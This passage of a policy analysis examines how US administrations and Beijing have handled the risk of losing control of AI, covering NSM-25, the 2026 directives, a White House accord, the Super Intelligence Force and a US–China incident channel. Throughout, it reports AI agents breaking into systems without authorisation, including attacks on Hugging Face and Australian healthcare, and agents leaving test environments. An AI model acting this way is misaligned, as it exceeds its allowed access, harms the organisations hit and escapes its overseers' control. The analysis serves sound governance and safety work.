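Presidents and their advisers have responded to the fear of losing control of AI in three ways. Some have treated unintended AI behavior as dangerous wherever it arises, which comes closest to the shared-vulnerability argument. Others have accepted that AI is dangerous but see the danger in Chinese models or in the United States losing its lead. A few have dismissed the fear as a hoax or a lobbying tactic. President Biden's main document on the subject treated the danger as shared but also relied on the American lead. President Trump's officials have talked mostly about China and keeping the lead, though after the break-ins of 2026 they also began asking American companies to keep their own models under control.

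### Biden's memorandum

In October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25. It does not use the phrase "loss of control", but several passages describe related risks. Biden wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. He defined AI safety to cover accidents and "unintended behavior" as well as malicious use.

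NSM-25 also gave the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The institute was to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development of other models that could do the same, which is close to recursive self-improvement.

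NSM-25's clearest reference to loss of control is in the definitions it takes from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order listed evading human control through deception among the abilities that make a model a serious security risk. An official would have had to look up the order to learn that the new guidance for developers covered this ability.

Most of the memorandum concerns misuse, foreign spies and getting agencies to adopt AI faster. It lists nine kinds of risk from the government's own use of AI, including leaked training data and poor performance, but not a system that works against its operators. It does warn that staff may rely too heavily on AI, which could lead to a passive loss of control.

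Biden made it American policy to support safer AI "worldwide", and asked the State Department for a strategy that included guidance on engaging with competitors. This fits the shared-vulnerability argument, under which Americans benefit when Chinese laboratories become safer. But he also said the effort was urgent because the United States risked losing ground to "strategic competitors", and wrote that giving up the American lead would reduce safety around the world. His administration therefore never had to choose between treating the danger as shared and attributing it to the loss of that lead.

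Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, so Trump inherited most of its deadlines, including the one for the first model tests. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day but did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026.

### Trump's first year

In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the US government could lead a pause in AI development if one became necessary. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. He did not deny that AI might be dangerous, and he neither proposed nor ruled out a pause that included China.

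David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, was more dismissive. In August 2025, he argued that "doomers" had wrongly predicted that one company's AI would improve itself and leave all others behind, when the leading models had remained close together. That October, he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would suit it. Sacks had a point about one company racing ahead, at least in 2025, but his evidence doesn't show that the leading models are controllable. If several companies have models of similar ability, there are more places where a loss of control could begin.

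Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. He was objecting to who would make the rules. His position is compatible with a direct agreement between the United States and China, but it rules out the kind of international body that the Gladstone plan proposed for checking safeguards in every country.

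The administration's written policy was more receptive than these remarks suggest. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", which makes their behavior hard to predict. It proposes a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to study interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control systems and resistance to deliberate attacks. Safety researchers had wanted the government to fund this work. The plan's stated reason for the program is that military commanders cannot use an unpredictable system where lives are at stake.

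The plan also has CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, chiefly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It describes the risks in American models as "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future", so testing these models shows what China will soon be able to do. The plan calls for CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' models, but doesn't call for the same search in American ones. When it calls for evaluating Chinese models for "alignment", it means alignment with Communist Party talking points.

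Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the plan's sections on testing, interpretability and incident response, and added that its value would depend on what agencies did with it. A supporter of the shared-vulnerability argument could accept nearly all of these measures. But the plan justifies them on grounds of reliability and competition, so officials would have little reason to continue the work if it slowed adoption.

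### Mythos and the June directives

Loss of control was still not prominent in the spring of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on military AI says that in March Trump proposed a national legislative framework on "the most pressing policy topics that AI presents". The topics it names include children, creators, free speech and the workforce, but not keeping AI under control.

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that only selected partners would get it at first, to let them strengthen their defenses. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the model alarmed governments, banks and utilities. The following month, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and completed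 more than 40 evaluations. Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do.

A May draft of the White House's executive order on frontier models would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, and companies can decline to take part. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, participation may become mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny from security officials.

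These rules were a response to skilled hacking, and the order covers models according to their cyber abilities. It would therefore not cover a model that was poor at hacking but resisted correction. OpenAI's models would probably have qualified in July. But the order provides for government access shortly before a release to partners, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them internally. China's pre-release checks have the same timing problem.

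Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether officials have since corrected this. They finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. An official said that industry partners would discuss the framework at a White House meeting, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

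Also in June, the administration suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A restriction based on nationality makes sense if the worry is misuse or theft. It would do much less about loss of control, since a model can exceed its instructions whoever is using it.

Trump's replacement for NSM-25 puts more emphasis on control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, requires military and intelligence agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the opposite of loss of control as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, is close to what researchers call alignment. The Pentagon's 2020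 ethical principles for AI had already included a similar requirement, calling for a way to deactivate systems that showed unintended behavior.

Two other provisions fit less well with that aim. NSPM-11 defines an AI incident in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including malfunctions and attacks on the system. The agents at Hugging Face don't fit this definition easily, because they performed alarmingly well. The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This is understandable, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But in July it was the developer that shut down the misbehaving models. If a similar model misbehaved on a military network, the Pentagon would need its own staff who could recognize the problem and stop it.

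Analysts disagreed about what the two June directives meant. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period when companies had been fairly free to do as they liked. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The text of NSPM-11 better supports the second reading, since it directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". The Pentagon had already agreed in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. The more widely agencies use frontier models, the more damage an American company's misaligned model could do inside the government. Wider use therefore makes the requirement for controllable AI more important and harder to meet.

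The security agencies' published views also emphasize competition. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of March 2025 warned that China aimed to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. NSPM-11 orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. Analysts could study how well Chinese laboratories control their models under that order, but its wording does not require them to. Both presidents' memorandums provided for classified annexes, so the agencies may have clearer, unpublished orders.

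### After the summer's break-ins

In September, two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Trump publicly called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection anyone needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Los Angeles Times reports. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

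A president can order agencies to act only after somebody tells him that something is wrong. OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were attacking another company. The "whoever wins" argument also holds only if the winner controls what it has built, which is the point in dispute.

Two weeks later, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

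The accord is nonetheless the first of Trump's AI documents described here to ask companies to prevent what happened in July. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies agree to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", and to monitor their models' alignment both during training and after release. The accord uses "alignment" as safety researchers do, whereas the Action Plan's request about Chinese models used it in a different sense.

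The accord has four layers. The first is the company's technical controls, and the second is an internal team with the power to make staff fix any problem it finds. An outside auditor would then check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee everything. An internal team like this, if it had authority over testing, might have stopped the test that OpenAI's on-call staff let continue in June despite an alert.

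The accord's weak point is auditing. It does not name a common auditor or set a testing method, and the companies will develop the standards among themselves. A company could choose an undemanding auditor and still meet its commitment. Because the accord creates no legal duties, the government could do little about a company that ignored it, except embarrass it or threaten to regulate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

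Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He took over the informal title of AI czar from Sacks, who had stepped down but still advised Trump. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

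The Force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Clayton's assignment includes planning for "SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. That phrase best fits a person using AI to do harm, although the planners could interpret it more broadly.

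Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," because falling behind increases the risks from America's adversaries, while being first makes it easier to deal with them. Being first does help with some risks, since a leading company discovers a new model's abilities before its rivals have them. But the leading company also has to control the model before anyone else has learned how, and in 2026 American companies discovered several failures only after their agents had broken into real systems.

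On September 30, shortly before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause and said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI to aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison supports stricter rules than the administration wants. In 1926, Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft, whereas Trump's June order says that nothing in its framework authorizes licensing for AI models.

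Clayton went a little further on October 17, when he said the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). As a reason, he cited a recent case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent a recurrence.

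He also said that developers cannot excuse themselves by pointing to an agent's autonomy: "If your product does that, you are responsible." His statement partly settles whom the government would hold responsible when an agent breaks in without instructions, which the June order left open. Holding developers responsible gives American companies a reason to take more care, but gives almost none to a Chinese laboratory with no business in the United States. And under a reporting rule, companies can report only the incidents they have noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in.

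### Divisions over Beijing

If a loss of control over AI in China would endanger Americans, American officials have a reason to discuss it with China. Shortly before President Xi's visit in September, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's advisers were divided over whether to negotiate at all, and that top officials doubted the United States could verify or enforce any agreement. The White House was considering a meeting with AI executives during the visit but did not plan to invite the Chinese.

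The two governments did agree on an incident channel that month, but days later, on September 29, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. He may have meant only that he opposed joint rules. A channel for warnings doesn't require a common regulator, and the doubts about verification hardly apply to it.

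Daniel Remler of CNAS gave the newspaper a more careful version of the skeptics' case. He said the Communist Party would certainly dislike an AI that undermined its rule, but it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing saw this as an international problem needing a negotiated solution, especially while it felt behind. This is a reason to expect little from talks, but a Chinese accident would be just as dangerous to Americans. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic & International Studies suspected that an outcome with few guardrails "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine".

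Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports talks but describes the danger as coming from China. On November 20, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His argument concerns misuse, and it is reasonable because better American models can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But a larger lead over China would not have protected any of the organizations that OpenAI's own agents affected.

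Trump sounded less dismissive in Shenzhen than he had in September. VOA reports that he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", much as Kratsios had at the United Nations. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", and added, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." These remarks are too vague to show that he believes people could lose control of AI, but they are hard to reconcile with calling the concern a hoax.

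### Did the argument move officials, or did the incidents?

The order of events gives a partial answer.

| Official step | What had recently happened | Main concern in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Warnings from researchers, but no publicly known escape | Misuse, with some testing for autonomy |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump had revoked Biden's AI order | Reliability and adversaries' abilities |
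| CAISI testing agreements, May 2026 | Anthropic had announced Mythos | National security risks, after alarm about hacking |
| Executive order and NSPM-11, June 2026 | Officials and companies were responding to Mythos | Cyber defense and faster military adoption, with controllable systems |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Agents had attacked Hugging Face and probed government sites | Internal controls, including against unintended hacking |
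| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | More reports of unauthorized activity | American leadership and incident reporting |

Before any known break-in, researchers' warnings had probably already prompted Biden's officials to write about AI evading human control and Trump's plan to propose research on controlling it. But the warnings led mainly to research proposals and voluntary tests. Trump's administration moved toward closer oversight of frontier models only after Mythos, when a model's skill at hacking frightened officials. The Los Angeles Times reports that frontier models had "spooked" parts of the administration into supporting a loose federal framework.

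The incidents seem to explain most of what came next. The accord's clause on unintended hacking describes what agents had done that summer, and Clayton cited the visa applications when he explained why he might require companies to report. Officials had known about the theoretical danger for years without asking companies to accept such a clause or to report.

Trump may also have wanted the accord as a way to respond to voters and company leaders without new regulation. AFP reported in Khaleej Times that voters wanted lawmakers to slow AI down, partly because they feared for their jobs, and that the midterm elections were weeks away. Some company leaders were calling for a slower pace. But fears about jobs and the coming elections do not by themselves explain the accord's clause about models hacking by accident.

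The incidents gave officials a reason to act, but they might have had less effect if researchers had not already explained what they could mean. An official who had never heard of misalignment could have seen the July attack as an ordinary security lapse, as Anthropic at first saw its own cases.

Apart from the incident channel, the administration's public policy barely reflects the shared-vulnerability argument's claim about accidents in Chinese laboratories. Clayton is well placed to change this, because he leads both the Force and the intelligence agencies that collect information on foreign AI. His February report could recommend that those agencies watch for losses of control abroad, which would give the argument more influence on American policy than it has had so far. If the report recommends only reporting rules for American companies, he will have learned from the summer's incidents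 without accepting the argument's main conclusion about China.

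## What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By December 2026, the two governments had made three written commitments on AI: to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, to hold a dialogue between officials on AI's risks and benefits, and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Only the third could help directly if a laboratory lost control of a system, and neither government has published rules for using the channel.

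### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023 and sent officials to Geneva the following May. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, then turned the conversation to export controls. Four months later, Chinese regulators published their first framework to discuss loss of control, so either official thinking changed quickly or the diplomats in Geneva did not represent it.

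The second explanation is plausible. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations overall, as climate talks had once done. Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks. The meeting produced no commitment.

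In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. The Geneva channel lapsed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

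The Lima statement concerns what commanders delegate to machines, but a laboratory can lose control of a system that nobody has connected to a weapon. The statement might still limit the damage, since an escaped system could not launch a missile without persuading or deceiving a person. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An army could keep its promise and still rely on AI to judge whether an incoming attack was real. If the AI was wrong, a person would make the decision based on its mistake.

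### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived official interest. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing, alarm in both capitals about the model's hacking skill had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. A senior American official said the form of any channel was "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic & International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

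On May 19, after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the report of his remarks by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives no date or agenda for the talks. The two sides agreed only to talk, and the fear behind the agreement was mostly about what people could do with a model like Mythos. OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until two months later.

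### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi's state visit to Washington, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The leaders then approved a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own list of results, with the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese list given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

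| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

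The two lists match closely except on the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry did not adopt that wording. The difference is mostly harmless because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. For example, a Chinese engineer who thought an "SI incident" had to involve superhuman AI might not report an ordinary AI agent that had hacked an American hospital.

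The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could be useful if an escaped AI system reached a military network. But Berkowitz (2026) noted the next day, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that neither government had explained what would count as an AI incident or what each would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing practices, but under both lists they have promised only to exchange views.

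It is unclear whether any dialogue sessions have taken place since. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they apparently count earlier discussions, perhaps the ones in New York, as the first. The Korea Times took the November date to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments kept to their schedule, but technical experts may not have met.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

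Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.

The published Chinese account is compatible with the American one but more general, and only the American account contains a military commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

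Even Bessent described that commitment in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* reports that he also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defenses that automatically shot down incoming missiles would break a rule requiring human involvement in every military decision, but probably not one requiring it only for launching major operations. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

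*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would put in place some "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these were. The United States is meanwhile expanding its use of autonomous weapons, and in September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones (Frudd, 2026).

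If both armies kept to the understanding, it would help prevent passive loss of control on the battlefield. A person involved in the decision might also hesitate before retaliating for an attack that turned out to be an accident. But the understanding would not help a company notice that its agents had left a test environment.

In September, two scholars proposed limits that come closer to addressing that problem, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted the US and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She warned that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim might not know whether anyone had ordered the attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University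 wanted both countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government had endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

The leaders also planned to meet in December at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. As of early that month, the G20 had made no publicly known commitment on AI. Sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) said American officials had already cut back the summit's agenda and treated it as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting. Anything new on AI would therefore be more likely to come from the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole.

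### Making the incident channel work

An incident channel could help after a loss of control because the victim's government may not know whether it is under attack. Zilan Qian of the research organization GovAI said in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that "it's not us intentionally hacking your critical infrastructure".

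The governments would first have to agree on what to report. A loss of control as IST defines it would be a good trigger for an urgent call. A developer should also call if it does not yet know whether it has stopped every copy. But if the governments used the channel only for urgent calls, it might go unused for years. They could also send routine notices when an agent has entered a system in the other country without permission and its developer has then stopped it. IST's warning scale would be less suitable as a trigger because the Hugging Face attack is hard to place on it.

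Each government would also need named people who can understand a technical warning and have the authority to act on it. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that existing crisis lines lack such expertise. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, roughly four times as long as OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

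The paper *Incident reporting* suggests working through national institutes, and names the American body now called CAISI and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA. Their staff could discuss server logs without waiting for diplomats. But an engineer at either institute might understand a warning immediately and still be unable to order a company to shut down a model, so the contact list should pair each institute with an official who can give that order. The list should also name posts rather than individuals, so that the channel does not lapse after an election as the Geneva one did.

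It is harder to settle whether reporting should be compulsory. *Incident reporting* argues that a voluntary, confidential system that punishes nobody is the most feasible, given the mistrust between the two countries. That is probably true between governments, since neither could force the other to report. At home, each government would still need a rule that makes companies report to it. Washington is considering one. China has a rule for serious cybersecurity incidents, but it may not cover every failure of control.

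Even a strict reporting rule would not make companies notice incidents sooner. Channel 4 News reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Australia's healthcare system in June, and that OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. A duty to report could have shortened the wait between August and September, but OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to discover the hack sooner. Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister could call Sam Altman to complain. If a Chinese ministry had found the same agents in its hospitals, it would have had less reason to accept that nobody had sent them.

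Confidentiality matters because a government will weigh the harm of reporting an accident against the risk of keeping quiet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting an accident does the government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment. If it says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that the other side finds the intrusion and mistakes it for an attack, which would do 20 units of harm. The expected harm of silence is 2, so reporting is better. But if the other side uses such reports to justify sanctions or tighter chip controls, the harm of reporting might rise to 3, making silence the better choice. A punishment meant to encourage safety could therefore lead governments to stop warning each other about accidents.

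The governments could agree to use incident reports only to contain the incident and prevent another, but American interests could make that difficult to promise. Former US officials argue that AI safety talks are worthwhile partly because they reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This is a sensible argument to make in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible. Neither government could be sure that the other's intelligence agencies would comply with the agreement, which is another reason to keep the first notices brief.

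A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Besides an explanation, the recipient should therefore ask for the addresses the agents were using, the time the developer shut them down, and help removing whatever they had left behind. If the intrusion continued after the supposed shutdown, either the explanation was false or the developer had not regained control, and each possibility would require a different urgent response.

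### Beijing's position

During the September visit, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He also called for dialogue to prevent its misuse and abuse, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. These remarks fit the shared-vulnerability argument, though Xi did not say an accident in one country could endanger the other.

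Beijing has shown no interest in slowing AI down, though the clearest statement of that position comes from Trump. During the visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026). Xi's quoted remarks do not confirm this, but he did say that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another" and stay within bounds, and China's safety framework makes promoting innovation its top priority. Trump is probably right about the policy, but Beijing may have reasons he did not mention, since a slowdown agreed now would leave Chinese laboratories behind.

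Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Beijing also wants looser restrictions on chips, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness between the countries means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Bessent, who arranged much of the dialogue, says the United States must stay ahead. The dialogue can continue despite this disagreement only if the two governments avoid the question of who should lead.

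A Tsinghua University expert quoted by AI Safety in China called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrower work, including exercises based on AI accidents and ways to communicate about incidents. She warned that a malfunctioning AI could look like a deliberate attack. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern, but her warning suggests that at least some influential Chinese experts now see it as a practical one.

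### Symbolism and habit

The first argument that the talks are symbolic is that they have produced little. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The most specific result in Shenzhen was a promise that one side described on television. Trump still says that "whoever wins SI wins", and his administration tightened chip controls three days before the meeting.

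Past crises also support the skeptics. Logogram notes that China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. China also left the Defense Telephone Link unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Chinese leaders seem to have regarded answering as a concession when they were angry, and an AI incident that damaged Chinese hospitals would provoke similar anger.

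Supporters reply that contact has to become routine before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for IST at the end of the September summit, acknowledged that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement but called for "a habit of talking". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren find that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see some value in attending.

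Politics has interrupted the maritime talks that serve as their model. China canceled the talks after Pelosi's visit but resumed them in 2024, whereas the Geneva dialogue on AI did not resume. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise valued the September summit for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

The skeptics are more accurate about the present, since nobody outside the two governments has seen the channel work. The argument for using it routinely is still persuasive, because routine contact takes little effort and reveals little. During the Cold War, operators of the line between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew that the other was listening. An AI channel could begin with a monthly test and a joint exercise based on the Hugging Face attack. The next time a company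 finds that its AI agents have done something minor on a computer in the other country, officials could send a notice through the channel and see whether anyone replies.
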